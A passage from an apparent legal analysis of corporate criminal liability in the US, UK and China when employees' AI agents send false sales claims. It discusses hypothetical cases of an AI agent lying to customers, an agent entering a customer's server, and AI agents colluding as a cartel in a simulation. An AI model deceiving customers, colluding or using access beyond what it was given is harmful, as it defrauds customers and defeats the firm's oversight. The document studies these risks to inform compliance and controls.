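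Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reports that Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry practice, was the first healthcare company to obtain a declination under the policy. In the May 2025 policy on which this one is modeled, the Department of Justice committed to publishing every declination, so a firm that comes forward should expect its customers to find out.

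The policy doesn't cover antitrust crimes, which come under the Antitrust Division's separate leniency program. That program generally protects only the first member of a conspiracy to report it. *DOJ Antitrust Division Issues Updated Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs* (Kowalczyk, Lindsay and Stilson, 2024) explains that the Division's own guidance on compliance programs closely follows the Criminal Division's. If two companies' AI agents formed a cartel like the one in the vending machine simulation, and managers at both found out and let it continue, each company would have an incentive to report it before the other did.

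The value of these concessions depends on how likely a charge is. The Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements (Jaeger, 2026). A recent Justice Department memo lists factors that "must" carry great weight when prosecutors consider corporate fraud charges, including whether a case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses (Law360, *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*). A lie to private software customers fits none of those three. A firm might reasonably decide to fix the problem quietly and wait, but prosecutors usually have five years to bring a wire fraud charge, and their priorities may change in that time.

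### What prosecutors ask about AI

The *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* has included detailed questions about AI since September 2024. Prosecutors ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, whether it manages that risk together with its other business risks, and how it trains employees to use the technology. They also ask how it reduces the risk of "deliberate or reckless misuse" by insiders, which would cover the salesperson in Case 1 and perhaps the one in Case 2. Other questions cover how the company limits unintended consequences, which is the problem in Case 3, and whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, which is the problem in Case 4.

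Two of the questions could be expensive to answer well. One is what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess its AI. A firm that replaced junior salespeople with AI agents would need to know how often the salespeople misled customers, which few firms are likely to have measured. The other is how quickly the company can detect and correct an AI decision that conflicts with its values. If an AI agent sends hundreds of emails a day, a quarterly audit would be too slow.

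The Department describes its questions as neither a checklist nor a formula, so a firm cannot know in advance whether reading one message in a hundred is enough. The document also discusses employees' messaging apps at length, including whether the company preserves business messages and can access them. That passage was written with people in mind, but it would be sensible to keep AI agents' instructions and logs to the same standard.

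Lawyers still treated the 2024 document as the main statement of the Department's expectations on AI in March 2026, when *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) advised companies on how to meet them. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced a second document, which gives guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence." *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (Compliance Week, 2026) reports that this is the Department's term for advanced AI, so the guidance also covers ordinary business tools. The guidance came from a task force that coordinates the Department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported the task force's creation a month earlier.

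Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo creates no new offense or legal regime, and that the Department says in it that it does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI. The Department says companies should have rigorous controls to make sure their AI works as planned, and should find and fix problems quickly. In the announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, more specifically called on companies to "scope agent authority," monitor the effects of AI in real time and welcome independent testing.

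The Department did not withdraw the 2024 questions in its announcement, so a firm should prepare for both documents. Weiss's first suggestion is probably the most useful for agents that employees deploy. A firm can let a sales AI agent draft emails but not send them, or read the customer database but not use any password it finds. Limits like these work even if no one predicts what false statements the agent will make.

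### Too broad and too narrow

Luskin objects that a firm can do everything prosecutors ask and still be guilty. Federal courts justify respondeat superior in criminal cases by saying that it encourages firms to prevent crime. Luskin argues that, on that reasoning, liability should stop once a firm has taken all reasonable care. His argument does not depend on whether the rule produces good results. He points to workplace harassment law, where the Supreme Court decided in the late 1990s that the main aim was prevention and allowed employers to rely on their preventive efforts in some cases. In securities law, Congress similarly exempted those who control a wrongdoer if they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Luskin wants the same defense in criminal law.

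Thomas agrees that the rule is too broad but thinks the harm is manageable, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which rules out many cases, and because prosecutors now routinely hold back when a firm has behaved well. Luskin replies that a firm has no right to this restraint, and the Department states that its charging principles create no rights that a defendant can enforce. An indictment may do most of the damage to a company that depends on its reputation or on public contracts, long before a judge considers its compliance program. Luskin also makes the economic argument that the rule distorts what firms spend on monitoring.

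AI agents make Luskin's due care defense more attractive but harder to apply. A firm that gives its salespeople AI agents may be removing colleagues who would have refused a dishonest order, as many of the human delegates did in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Under the present rule, that choice doesn't affect the firm's guilt. Under Luskin's defense, a jury would have to decide whether the firm had made up for the lost refusals, which seems a better question than whether one salesperson lied. But the firm would hold nearly all the evidence and would have a strong incentive to write a compliance manual that impresses the jury.

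Thomas worries more about the crimes that the rule does not cover. Because one person must have committed every element of the crime, a firm escapes liability when its employees each contributed a part, or when nobody can separate their contributions. Companies exist to combine many people's work. The more a wrong results from the organization as a whole, and the more inclined people are to blame the organization for it, the less likely prosecutors are to find one guilty employee. Thomas, writing before businesses commonly used AI agents, expected machine learning to make this worse. If AI agents copy a false claim from a shared file and send it to fifty customers, the firm may have committed no crime even if it had no controls, yet a firm with excellent controls is guilty if it has one dishonest salesperson.

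Thomas also suggests that the rule helps explain why prosecutors convict so many very small firms, where it is easier to find one person who did everything. That is plausible, but large companies are also more likely to settle without a conviction, which would produce the same pattern.

Collective knowledge is the obvious way to reach the cases Thomas has in mind, but few courts have been willing to use it to establish an intent to deceive. There is also a principled reason not to convict these firms of fraud. If nobody meant to cheat the customers, a conviction would declare a dishonesty that no one at the firm had. The customers can still sue for their money, and a regulator can still penalize the firm. Thomas would reply that the firm may deserve blame for the way it organized the work. Respondeat superior gives a court no way to convict the firm of that, but a legislature could make failing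 to prevent the crime an offense in its own right.

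## United Kingdom: the crime of failing to prevent

The UK Parliament has made it a crime for an organization to fail to prevent bribery, fraud, or assistance with tax evasion. It was addressing the opposite of the American problem: prosecutors could rarely convict a large company of a crime that required a guilty mind, because English courts looked for that guilty mind only among the people at the company's very top.

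### Why large companies escaped

The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco supermarket advertised cheap washing powder, ran out of the cheap packets and charged a customer the full price. The store manager should have noticed. A company had a defense if it had taken proper care and the mistake was the fault of "another person", and Tesco blamed the manager. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted this defense. It held that only people who act as the company's "directing mind and will" count as the company, and that the manager of one store among hundreds did not.

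The directing mind was typically a member of the board, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The directing mind test worked for small firms, whose owners often make every decision themselves. In a large company, directors rarely handle the transaction in which a crime occurs. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, a manslaughter prosecution of its operator collapsed because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough was individually guilty. That disaster and others led to a separate homicide offense for organizations, as Green recounts in *The story of corporate manslaughter*.

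Even a chief executive might not be senior enough to make a company criminally liable. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, charged Barclays over money the bank raised from Qatar in 2008, but two courts rejected the charges in 2018. Top executives had negotiated the deal, but the board had kept the final say, so the executives were not the bank's directing mind for that purpose. A company could therefore reduce its criminal risk by spreading decisions among people who were not its directing mind, which gave it little reason to supervise them.

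Failure-to-prevent offenses avoid the question of whose state of mind counts as the company's. If prosecutors prove that someone working for the company committed an underlying crime, the company is guilty of a separate crime unless it proves that its procedures were good enough. This defense is close to the due care defense that Luskin wants in the United States. The offenses do less to answer Thomas, because prosecutors must still show that somebody committed the whole underlying crime.

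### The three offenses

| | Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Criminal Finances Act 2017, sections 45 and 46 | Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 2011 | September 2017 | September 2025 |
| Underlying crime | Bribery | Helping someone evade UK tax (section 45) or foreign tax (section 46) | Listed frauds |
| Organizations covered | Businesses of any size | Companies and partnerships of any size | Large organizations |
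| Intended benefit | Business, or an advantage in business, for the firm | None required | Any benefit to the firm or its clients |
| Defense | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures | Reasonable procedures |

The tax offense involves wrongdoing by two people besides the firm, a taxpayer who evades tax and an associated person who helps. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) lists employees, legal agents and contractors as examples of people who might help. The difference between "adequate" and "reasonable" procedures probably matters little, because a House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 thought "adequate" should not demand more than was reasonable in the circumstances.

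### The fraud offense, element by element

The fraud offense is the most relevant to the salesperson in the test cases. It applies to large organizations, which the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 defines as those that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. A parent company includes its subsidiaries' figures. A small subsidiary of a large group can also be guilty if its own employee commits fraud to benefit it. These thresholds don't measure how many people a firm can reach, so a start-up with 40 employees would usually be exempt even if its AI agents emailed as many customers as a multinational's.

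The offense requires that an associated person commit the underlying crime while acting in that role. Employees, legal agents and subsidiaries are automatically associated persons, and so is anyone else while performing services for or on behalf of the organization. The Home Office's 2024 guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, excludes people who only provide services to the organization, such as outside lawyers and accountants. By the same reasoning, a developer that only sells the firm an AI tool would not usually count, but a contractor that used AI agents to run the firm's sales campaign would. An AI agent probably could not itself be an associated person, since the offense requires a person who commits fraud.

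The listed frauds include fraud by false representation, false accounting, fraudulent trading and cheating the public revenue. Helping someone else commit one of them also counts. Prosecutors do not have to charge the individual, but if no court has convicted that person, they must prove the fraud to the criminal standard in the company's trial.

The associated person must also intend to benefit the organization or, in some circumstances, its clients. This does not have to be the main motive, and the intended benefit does not have to occur. In one of the Home Office's examples, a salesperson misleads customers to earn more commission. A court can infer an intention to benefit the company, because the salesperson earns commission only if the company makes the sale. A company can't be liable for a fraud meant to benefit its clients if the company was the intended victim.

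The offense also covers foreign companies when part of the fraud, or the resulting gain or loss, takes place in the UK. An American software firm whose salesperson uses an AI agent to lie to customers in Leeds could therefore face charges in both countries, but only in the UK could it defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

### What makes procedures reasonable

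The firm has to prove its defense on the balance of probabilities. The court considers the procedures in place when the fraud occurred, so the firm can't rely on later improvements. American prosecutors, by contrast, also give credit for the state of the compliance program at the time they decide whether to charge.

The Home Office sets out six principles: commitment from top management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence on the people who work for the organization, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. These are advisory, so a firm that departs from them can still have a defense. Following them may not be enough if the firm ignored a risk particular to its business.

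A risk assessment comes closest to being compulsory, because a court will rarely think it reasonable for a firm to have skipped it. The guidance suggests looking for opportunities, motives and rationalizations for fraud. A firm should ask whether some people work with minimal oversight, whether bonuses or deadlines encourage dishonesty, and whether new technologies such as AI create new ways to commit fraud. The salesperson in Case 2, who wants twenty contracts by Friday and has an AI agent that nobody checks, raises all three concerns. The salesperson can also easily rationalize the result by blaming the software.

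A firm that decides not to act on a risk should record the decision and who authorized it. People who did not design the controls should test them. The guidance says firms typically review their risk assessments every year or two, which is not often enough for AI agents if the underlying model changes every few months.

Apart from the question about new opportunities, the guidance mentions AI only as a possible means of detecting fraud. But it says courts should expect more of a firm that has more control over the person acting for it. A firm can usually control an AI agent more closely than an employee, because it can read every message the agent writes, withhold passwords and require approval before anything is sent. A jury might reasonably expect the firm to use some of that control.

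The SFO also looks for evidence that a program works in practice. When it assessed the anti-bribery program of Ultra Electronics, a British defense manufacturer, it reviewed the company's policies, training records, expense claims and management structure. In a fraud case involving AI agents, the equivalent of expense claims might be the agents' permissions and sent messages.

### An announcement drafted by AI

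WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) applies the fraud offense to a listed company that uses AI to draft a stock market announcement. The draft says a major project has become a profitable contract, but nobody has signed it. The finance director knows a deal is very likely but not certain, and approves the draft without qualification to raise the share price. The director also assumes the company can blame the AI system if anyone later questions the statement. The negotiations then fail.

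The AI system's role would be largely irrelevant, because the company adopted the statement by releasing it. Investigators would focus on what the director knew and whether ordinary decent people would think the director dishonest. The director might argue that the company expected the contract. That would explain a forecast, but the announcement said the deal had already happened, and the plan to blame the software suggests that the director knew this claim was a problem.

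The case would be harder to prove if the director had not known about the negotiations and had approved the draft unread. Even then, the offense requires only knowledge that a statement *might* be untrue or misleading. If the company had trained the director on how AI systems invent facts, prosecutors could argue that the director recognized that risk and chose not to check. WilmerHale thinks AI only marginally increases the chance that a court finds someone dishonest. That seems right, since many people who approve a draft without checking it are merely careless.

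Investigators would also want the instructions the director typed. A request to "highlight commercial progress" would by itself be weak evidence of dishonesty, but an instruction to describe the contract as signed would be strong evidence. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that prosecutors will see more of the vague instructions, because people cheated most when they could set a goal without spelling out the lie.

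The same records can help the company prove that it had reasonable procedures. It would need to show who reviewed the announcement, which sources they checked and what they changed. WilmerHale recommends keeping prompts, drafts and approval records, having a person check each external statement against its sources, and reviewing the risks whenever the model or its use changes significantly. Training records can hurt the director while helping the company, because they show that the director knew the risk and that the company warned of it.

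A cynical firm might still prefer to keep no records, since prosecutors have to prove the underlying fraud before the firm needs a defense. This is risky because if prosecutors can prove the fraud from customers' copies of the false statements and a colleague's testimony, the firm will have little evidence for its defense. Destroying documents relevant to an investigation can also be a crime.

### Cases 1 and 2

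In Case 1, the salesperson orders the lie about the safety certificate and so commits fraud by false representation. The firm is large, the salesperson is an employee doing sales work, and the lie is meant to benefit the firm. The firm is therefore guilty unless it can prove that its procedures were reasonable.

If the firm approved the AI agent's connection to its email and customer database without asking whether salespeople might use the agent to lie, its defense would probably fail. It would have a much better chance if it had assessed that risk, trained its salespeople, limited the agent to approved claims about safety, and regularly checked its messages. A determined salesperson might still get around these controls, but the law requires only reasonable procedures. In the United States, the firm would be guilty whether or not it had taken these steps.

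Case 2 is a closer call in England than under American law, where a suspicion may not be enough. In England, the salesperson needs to know only that the statements might be untrue. In *R v Augunas* (2013), the Court of Appeal said that people have that knowledge if they willfully shut their eyes to obvious doubts about what they are representing. A salesperson who suspects that the AI agent is lying and avoids opening the sent messages might fit that description.

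It is less clear that the salesperson made the statements. They set the target innocently and afterwards only let the AI agent continue. English criminal law does not usually punish people for doing nothing, but there are exceptions for people who create a danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he had accidentally started the fire and then did nothing about it. No court appears to have extended this reasoning to false emails from an AI agent.

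In Case 2, prosecutors would have an arguable case only about messages sent after the salesperson began to suspect the AI agent of lying. They would probably fail to prove fraud to the criminal standard, in which case the firm would not be guilty either. The case would be much stronger if the salesperson gave the agent another target the following week, because the salesperson would then have acted while already suspicious. The firm would then have to defend its procedures.

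### When a senior manager commits the crime

Parliament has also replaced the directing mind test with a broader one, senior manager attribution, which makes an organization guilty of a crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The 2023 Act introduced this rule for economic crimes, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended it to all crimes from June 29, 2026. According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in making decisions about, managing or organizing all or a substantial part of the organization's activities.

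Job titles do not determine who qualifies. The director of all sales at the firm in the test cases probably qualifies, but the leader of a five-person sales team probably does not. CMS expects early prosecutions to test the definition and the limits of apparent authority.

The organization has no reasonable procedures defense under this rule (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026). Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone meant to benefit the organization (Clifford Chance, *Failure to prevent fraud*, 2026). The organization can be liable even when it was the victim of its manager's crime (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026). For crimes by senior managers, the UK rule is therefore harsher than respondeat superior, which requires the offender to have acted at least partly to benefit the firm.

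If the sales director in Case 1, rather than the salesperson, had told the AI agent to claim the certificate, the firm would be guilty of the fraud itself, however good its controls. The finance director in WilmerHale's example is probably a senior manager too, so that company might be unable to use its procedures as a defence.

The new rule also covers crimes that no failure-to-prevent offense does. CMS gives the example of a senior manager who approves unauthorized access to a computer, perhaps to spy on a competitor. But if a junior salesperson deliberately sent an AI agent into a customer's server, a UK firm would normally escape liability for the computer crime, because the salesperson is too junior for senior manager attribution and computer misuse is not among the crimes a firm must prevent. A US firm could be guilty under respondeat superior. In Case 4, the salesperson did not order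 the intrusion, so prosecution would be even harder.

Prosecutors still weigh compliance when deciding whether to charge. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects them to consider reporting lines, training, monitoring and internal audits. That gives a firm a reason to supervise its senior managers, but a weaker one than a defense in court would give.

The lack of a defense complicates the advice to make a senior manager responsible for high-risk uses of AI. This improves oversight, but it also puts someone whose crimes count as the firm's own in charge of the AI agents' statements. The added risk is limited, because a manager who carelessly overlooks a false email has not committed fraud. The risk grows if the manager learns of the false statements and approves more of them.

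### How prosecutors have used the offenses

The first jury to consider the adequate procedures defense rejected it. In *R v Skansen* (2018), a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees had won contracts worth £6 million after its managing director bribed a client's project manager. New management discovered the payments, stopped the last one and went to the authorities. The company argued that a firm its size needed only simple controls, and pointed to its general policies on honesty, its contract terms and its checks on payments. The jury convicted the company, but it was by then dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment. Juries do not give reasons, but the company's lack of a specific anti-bribery policy may have counted against it. A firm that relied on a general code of conduct to govern its AI agents would run a similar risk.

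Larger companies have usually settled. On May 1, 2026, a judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics for failing to prevent bribery linked to public contracts in Oman and Algeria. According to New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026), it was the SFO's first such agreement in five years and followed a run of collapsed prosecutions. Ultra agreed to pay a penalty of about £10 million and £4.8 million in costs, and to report on its compliance program annually for three years.

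Hilliard (2026), the judge who approved the agreement in *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings*, set out how the parties had calculated the penalty. They started with the £6.79 million in profits that Ultra had expected from the three contracts and tripled it because the offending was serious and sustained. They took 45% off for Ultra's admissions and cooperation, then 10% off the remainder because the offenses overlapped. This produced a penalty of £10,083,150, even though Ultra had failed to win either Algerian contract and had lost about £31.8 million on the Omani one. A firm can likewise expect a penalty based on the sales it hoped to make from an AI agent's lies, even if customers never paid.

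Ultra had a compliance program at the time of the bribery but accepted that its procedures had been inadequate. The program counted slightly in the company's favor but did not move it out of the high culpability category. New owners later replaced the management, appointed a compliance chief who reported to the board, and drastically reduced the use of intermediaries, through whom the bribery had taken place.

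The SFO charged no individuals, and Hilliard made no findings against any. In a settlement, the company and prosecutors can agree that the underlying crime happened without a jury testing the evidence. That could matter considerably in a case like Case 2, where a jury might not be sure that the salesperson committed fraud, but the company might prefer settling to waiting for a verdict.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, brought its first case under the tax offense in August 2025, almost eight years after the offense took effect. Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm near Manchester, was charged over an alleged fraud involving tax credits for research. The trial is provisionally set for September 27, 2027. Mayer Brown reports that by the end of 2024, HMRC had reviewed and rejected 114 possible cases and had 11 investigations open.

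Prosecutors had not publicly used the fraud offense by August 2026, according to Clifford Chance, and no case appears to have become public since. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how they will use the offense, because it covers only frauds from September 2025 onward and large investigations take years. In *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics*, Trowers & Hamlins expects the first cases to end in settlements rather than trials. If so, firms may wait a long time for a jury to decide what reasonable supervision of an AI agent involves.

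### Whether to self-report

A company that discovers a crime has less to gain from reporting it in the United Kingdom than in the United States. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025), updated in October 2026, promises that, barring exceptional circumstances, a company that reports promptly and cooperates fully will be invited to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement. The US Department of Justice promises not to charge a qualifying company. A British company that reports can still expect a substantial penalty and needs a judge's approval for the agreement.

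The extra discount for settling is also modest. A company that pleads guilty at the first opportunity normally gets a third off its fine, while one that settles early and cooperates in an exemplary way can get half off. Ultra got 45% off because it disclosed the conduct in Oman late. Avoiding a conviction may be worth more than the extra discount, especially to a company that sells to governments.

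The Serious Fraud Office expects a company that finds direct evidence of its own offending to report it soon afterwards, and does not expect a full investigation first. In Case 1, the salesperson's typed instruction could be such evidence. The firm would then have little time to find out whether other salespeople had done the same, although under the guidance it should also take proportionate steps to establish the full extent of the offending.

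Since October 2026, a company's lawyers can discuss a possible self-report with the SFO's head of legal services without naming the company. In *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that this will remove much uncertainty, because an account vague enough to hide the company's identity will get only vague reassurance. A company that doesn't report can still get a settlement if it cooperates exceptionally well after the SFO finds out.

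A firm has less reason to report itself when discovery is unlikely, and the government is trying to make discovery more likely. On the day of the SFO's announcement, the government said it would go ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. An employee who saw the AI agent's false emails might then have a financial reason to report them before the firm did.

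Reporting is even riskier when a senior manager committed the crime. Clifford Chance explains that deferred prosecution agreements are available only for certain economic crimes, while the rule attributing senior managers' crimes to their firms now covers every crime. A firm that reported a director for ordering an AI agent to break into a competitor's server might be unable to negotiate such an agreement or raise a compliance defense if prosecutors charged it.

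## China: crimes committed by the unit

In China, a company is usually guilty of a crime only if its leaders decided on it or knowingly let it happen. Unlike in the United States, an employee's crime does not automatically become the employer's, and China has no equivalent of the British offense of failing to prevent fraud. Legislators have also decided for each crime whether an organization can commit it.

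### What Articles 30 and 31 provide

China's 1979 criminal code had no general provision for punishing organizations. Legislators first made them punishable in 1987, for smuggling, and added a general rule when they rewrote the code in 1997. Under Article 30 of the National People's Congress's *Criminal Law* (中华人民共和国刑法), a company, enterprise, institution, state organ or association that commits a socially harmful act is criminally liable if the law makes that act a unit crime. "Unit" translates *danwei*, an everyday word for the organization someone works for, which can be a hospital or government office as well as a business.

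Under Article 31, the court usually fines the unit and also sentences the managers and other people directly responsible, which Chinese lawyers call double punishment. A few provisions depart from this. For example, when a state body illegally shares out public assets among its staff, Article 396 punishes only the people responsible, presumably because any fine would also come out of public money.

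Double punishment makes it important to know who is "directly responsible." The Supreme People's Court gave guidance on this in January 2001, in the minutes of a conference on financial crime held the previous September. It described the directly responsible managers as those who decided on, approved, suggested, condoned or directed the crime. Others are directly responsible if they carried out the crime and played a significant part in it, and they can be ordinary employees. But courts should generally not treat people as directly responsible if they only took part on a leader's orders. A junior employee accused of a crime may therefore benefit from arguing that the crime was the company's.

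### Which crimes a unit can commit

In *组织体刑事责任论及其应用* ("Organizational Criminal Responsibility and Its Application"), Tsinghua University law professor Li Hong counts more than 160 offenses that a unit can commit, about a third of all the offenses in the code. Convictions are rare, however. Li searched a national database of judgments and found that unit crimes made up less than about one in a thousand criminal cases.

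The list includes some of the crimes that an employee might commit with an AI agent, but not all of them.

| Offense | Article | Can a unit commit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract fraud | 224 | Yes, under Article 231 |
| False advertising | 222 | Yes, under Article 231 |
| Ordinary fraud | 266 | No |
| Loan fraud | 193 | No |
| Computer intrusion | 285 | Yes, since November 2015 |
| Infringing citizens' personal information | 253-1 | Yes |

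Theft is not a crime for which Chinese law punishes units, so a court cannot convict a factory whose managers arrange to steal electricity for it. It was once unclear whether a court could convict the managers, since the theft was arguably the factory's. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2014) settled the point in a binding interpretation of Article 30. If a unit commits a crime for which the law does not punish units, courts can convict the people who organized, planned or carried it out.

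A firm can be guilty of contract fraud, but only people can be guilty of ordinary fraud. Contract fraud means cheating the other party out of property while making or performing a contract, with the purpose of unlawfully keeping that property. If an AI agent's lies led customers to sign software contracts, the crime could be contract fraud. If the agent tricked strangers into sending money to a fake charity, the crime would probably be ordinary fraud.

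Courts have sometimes used another offence to cover a gap in the list of crimes a unit can commit. A unit cannot be convicted of loan fraud, but under the 2001 minutes a court can convict it of contract fraud if it tricked a bank into a loan agreement and plainly never meant to repay.

In the Ninth Amendment to the code, legislators made units punishable for computer intrusion, as well as the people responsible. Previously, the Supreme People's Court and Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2011) had directed courts to punish only the responsible people when they committed such crimes in a unit's name. Breaking into a government, defense or advanced science system is a crime in itself. For any other system, intrusion is a crime only if the intruder also takes data or gains control of the system, and the circumstances are serious.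 An AI agent that only logged in to a customer's server, as in Case 4, might not meet those conditions.

### When the crime belongs to the unit

Articles 30 and 31 do not explain how to tell a unit's crime from an employee's, so judges rely on several texts that the Supreme People's Court issued, alone or with other bodies. Under a 1999 interpretation, people are guilty as individuals if they set up a company in order to commit crimes, or if they use a unit's name without permission to commit a crime and divide the proceeds among themselves. The 2001 minutes treat a crime as the unit's if someone commits it in the unit's name and the unit gets the proceeds.

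Read literally, that test would make a company liable for almost any salesperson who lied to customers on its behalf, much as respondeat superior would. A narrower 2002 opinion on smuggling requires a collective decision by the unit, or the decision or consent of its head or another authorized person. It also requires either that the smuggling was for the unit's improper benefit or that most of the proceeds went to the unit.

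In *合规无罪抗辩第一案* ("The First Not-Guilty Compliance Defense"), Chen Ruihua (2020), a law professor at Peking University, defines a unit crime as one that responsible people commit in the unit's name and for its benefit, and that reflects the unit's overall will. Chen says there is little dispute when the board approved the crime or the company's legal representative carried it out. The difficult cases involve large companies' branch employees, whom the leadership may never have met.

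A unit can also be guilty of a crime because its leaders tolerated it. In 2019, the Supreme People's Court and other agencies issued minutes on pollution cases. They treat pollution for the unit's benefit as a unit crime if the unit's controller, its head or the executive in charge of the area learns that a member is committing the offense and approves it afterwards, condones it or tacitly permits it. The minutes apply only to pollution, but if courts reasoned the same way about fraud, a sales director who learned that AI agents were lying to customers and let them continue could make the company guilty.

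### The Nestlé case

The best-known test of an employer's responsibility for a branch employee's crime involved Nestlé's Chinese company. According to Huanqiu's *连续遭遇食品安全事件 雀巢而立之年的信任危机* ("Nestlé's Crisis of Trust"), the company's staff wanted newborns in certain hospitals to have its formula as their "first mouthful of milk."

According to Chen, between 2011 and September 2013 Nestlé's infant nutrition marketing manager for northwest China and its regional manager for Gansu province told four employees to get personal information from hospital staff. The employees cultivated contacts at several hospitals in Lanzhou and paid them. Three maternity nurses together supplied 3,794 records for 24,855 yuan, or about 6.5 yuan a record.

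Prosecutors charged the six Nestlé employees and the three nurses with infringing citizens' personal information, a crime that carries up to seven years in prison, according to the law firm Dacheng (2022). They did not charge Nestlé. Several of the employees said they had collected the information to complete tasks the company had set.

The court considered extensive evidence about Nestlé's rules. The company barred employees from approaching pregnant women and new mothers to sell formula, from collecting personal information without approval, and from offering medical staff money or gifts. It required nutrition staff to take training on these rules and sign a promise to follow them. Test results showed that all six defendants had taken the training.

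Nestlé also said that, in the tasks the employees had mentioned, an outside nutrition center assessed their work by phoning consumers who had volunteered their contact details. It said that the purpose of the tasks was not to collect this information and that it never paid medical staff for it. But because the assessment depended on having consumers' phone numbers, it may have given employees a reason to buy them.

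On October 31, 2016, a district court in Lanzhou convicted all nine defendants. On appeal, the marketing manager said his actions were the company's, and a lawyer for another employee argued that this was a unit crime. They could argue this even though Nestlé was not on trial, because Chinese courts can sentence individuals as those responsible for a unit's crime even when prosecutors have not charged the unit.

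The Lanzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected the appeals on May 31, 2017, without a hearing. It held that a unit crime must be committed for the unit's illegal gain and must be decided on collectively or by the person in charge. The company's handbook and code of conduct prohibited the offense. The employees had broken these rules to improve their own performance figures, so they were responsible for the crime, not the company.

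This reasoning depends on an act benefiting either the employee or the company, but selling more formula benefited both. Under the UK Home Office's guidance, a court can infer that a salesperson who lies for commission also means to benefit the company. In the United States, Hilton was convicted despite its instructions to its purchasing agent. Under a British failure-to-prevent offense, the rules and training would only count toward the company's defense.

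Chen accepts that the employees were acting as Nestlé staff and for Nestlé's benefit. He defends the result by arguing that their conduct did not reflect the company's will. Its leaders had neither authorized the purchases nor received reports about them, and leaders of a company with thousands of employees cannot know what each one is doing. Chen thinks that if Nestlé had neglected training and supervision, it might have been negligent or might have knowingly let the crime happen, but its rules and training ruled out both. Negligence should not matter for this crime, which requires intention, but deliberately leaving staff unsupervised could matter.

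Chinese lawyers have called this the first case of a corporate compliance defense. The name is slightly misleading, because the company was never a defendant and the law contained no such defense. Chinese courts are not bound by an intermediate court's ruling, but the case shows how valuable a written prohibition can be to a company when its managers, and not just its junior staff, organize the crime.

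### Should compliance decide guilt or only punishment?

Zhu (2025), in *中国における法人処罰をめぐる近時の動向 (1)* ("Recent Trends in Corporate Punishment in China"), distinguishes the traditional account of unit crime from two newer ones, one based on the organization itself and one based on breach of an objective duty. Compliance has a different role in each of the three.

On the traditional account, a unit's guilt comes from the people who run it, so a compliance program has little to do with guilt and can only be a reason for lighter punishment. If the leaders ordered the crime, the rules they wrote cannot excuse the company. If they knew nothing about it, the company is innocent even without a program.

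Li Hong argues that a court should infer a company's will from its structure, rules and culture as well as from senior managers' decisions, because those features influence what employees think and do. The court would first identify the harmful act that an employee committed on company business, and then consider whether the act expressed the company's will. A good compliance program can therefore help clear the company even if a manager was involved, while a company whose policies encouraged the crime could be guilty even without a recorded decision by its leaders.

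Under the duty-based account, a company is at fault if it fails to manage its business properly. This account is closest to the British offenses, although British law requires the company to prove that its procedures were good enough. In China, prosecutors would normally have to prove the company's failure.

The practical argument for letting compliance affect guilt is that companies need a reason to pay for compliance programs. Chen complained in 2020 that Chinese regulators were pushing companies to build these programs while criminal law offered no clear reward for doing so. The main danger is that prohibitions are easy to write. A company could ban false claims in its handbook, set sales targets that nobody could meet honestly, and let its employees take the blame.

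Li Hong's approach deals with this danger better than the Lanzhou ruling does, because a court would consider the targets along with the handbook. The approach would also suit AI agents, whose instructions are part of how the firm organizes its work. A ban in those instructions is stronger evidence of what the firm wanted than a handbook that no AI agent reads, and it may also work, as it did in the coffee simulation.

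### Cases 1 and 2

In Case 1, the salesperson orders the lie about the safety certificate, but it is not obvious which crime this is in China. Contract fraud requires a purpose of unlawfully keeping the customer's money. If the firm delivers working software at an ordinary price, a court may treat the lie as a civil matter. American prosecutors do not face this problem with wire fraud after *Kousisis*. The lie could also be false advertising if the circumstances are serious, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat individual sales emails as advertising.

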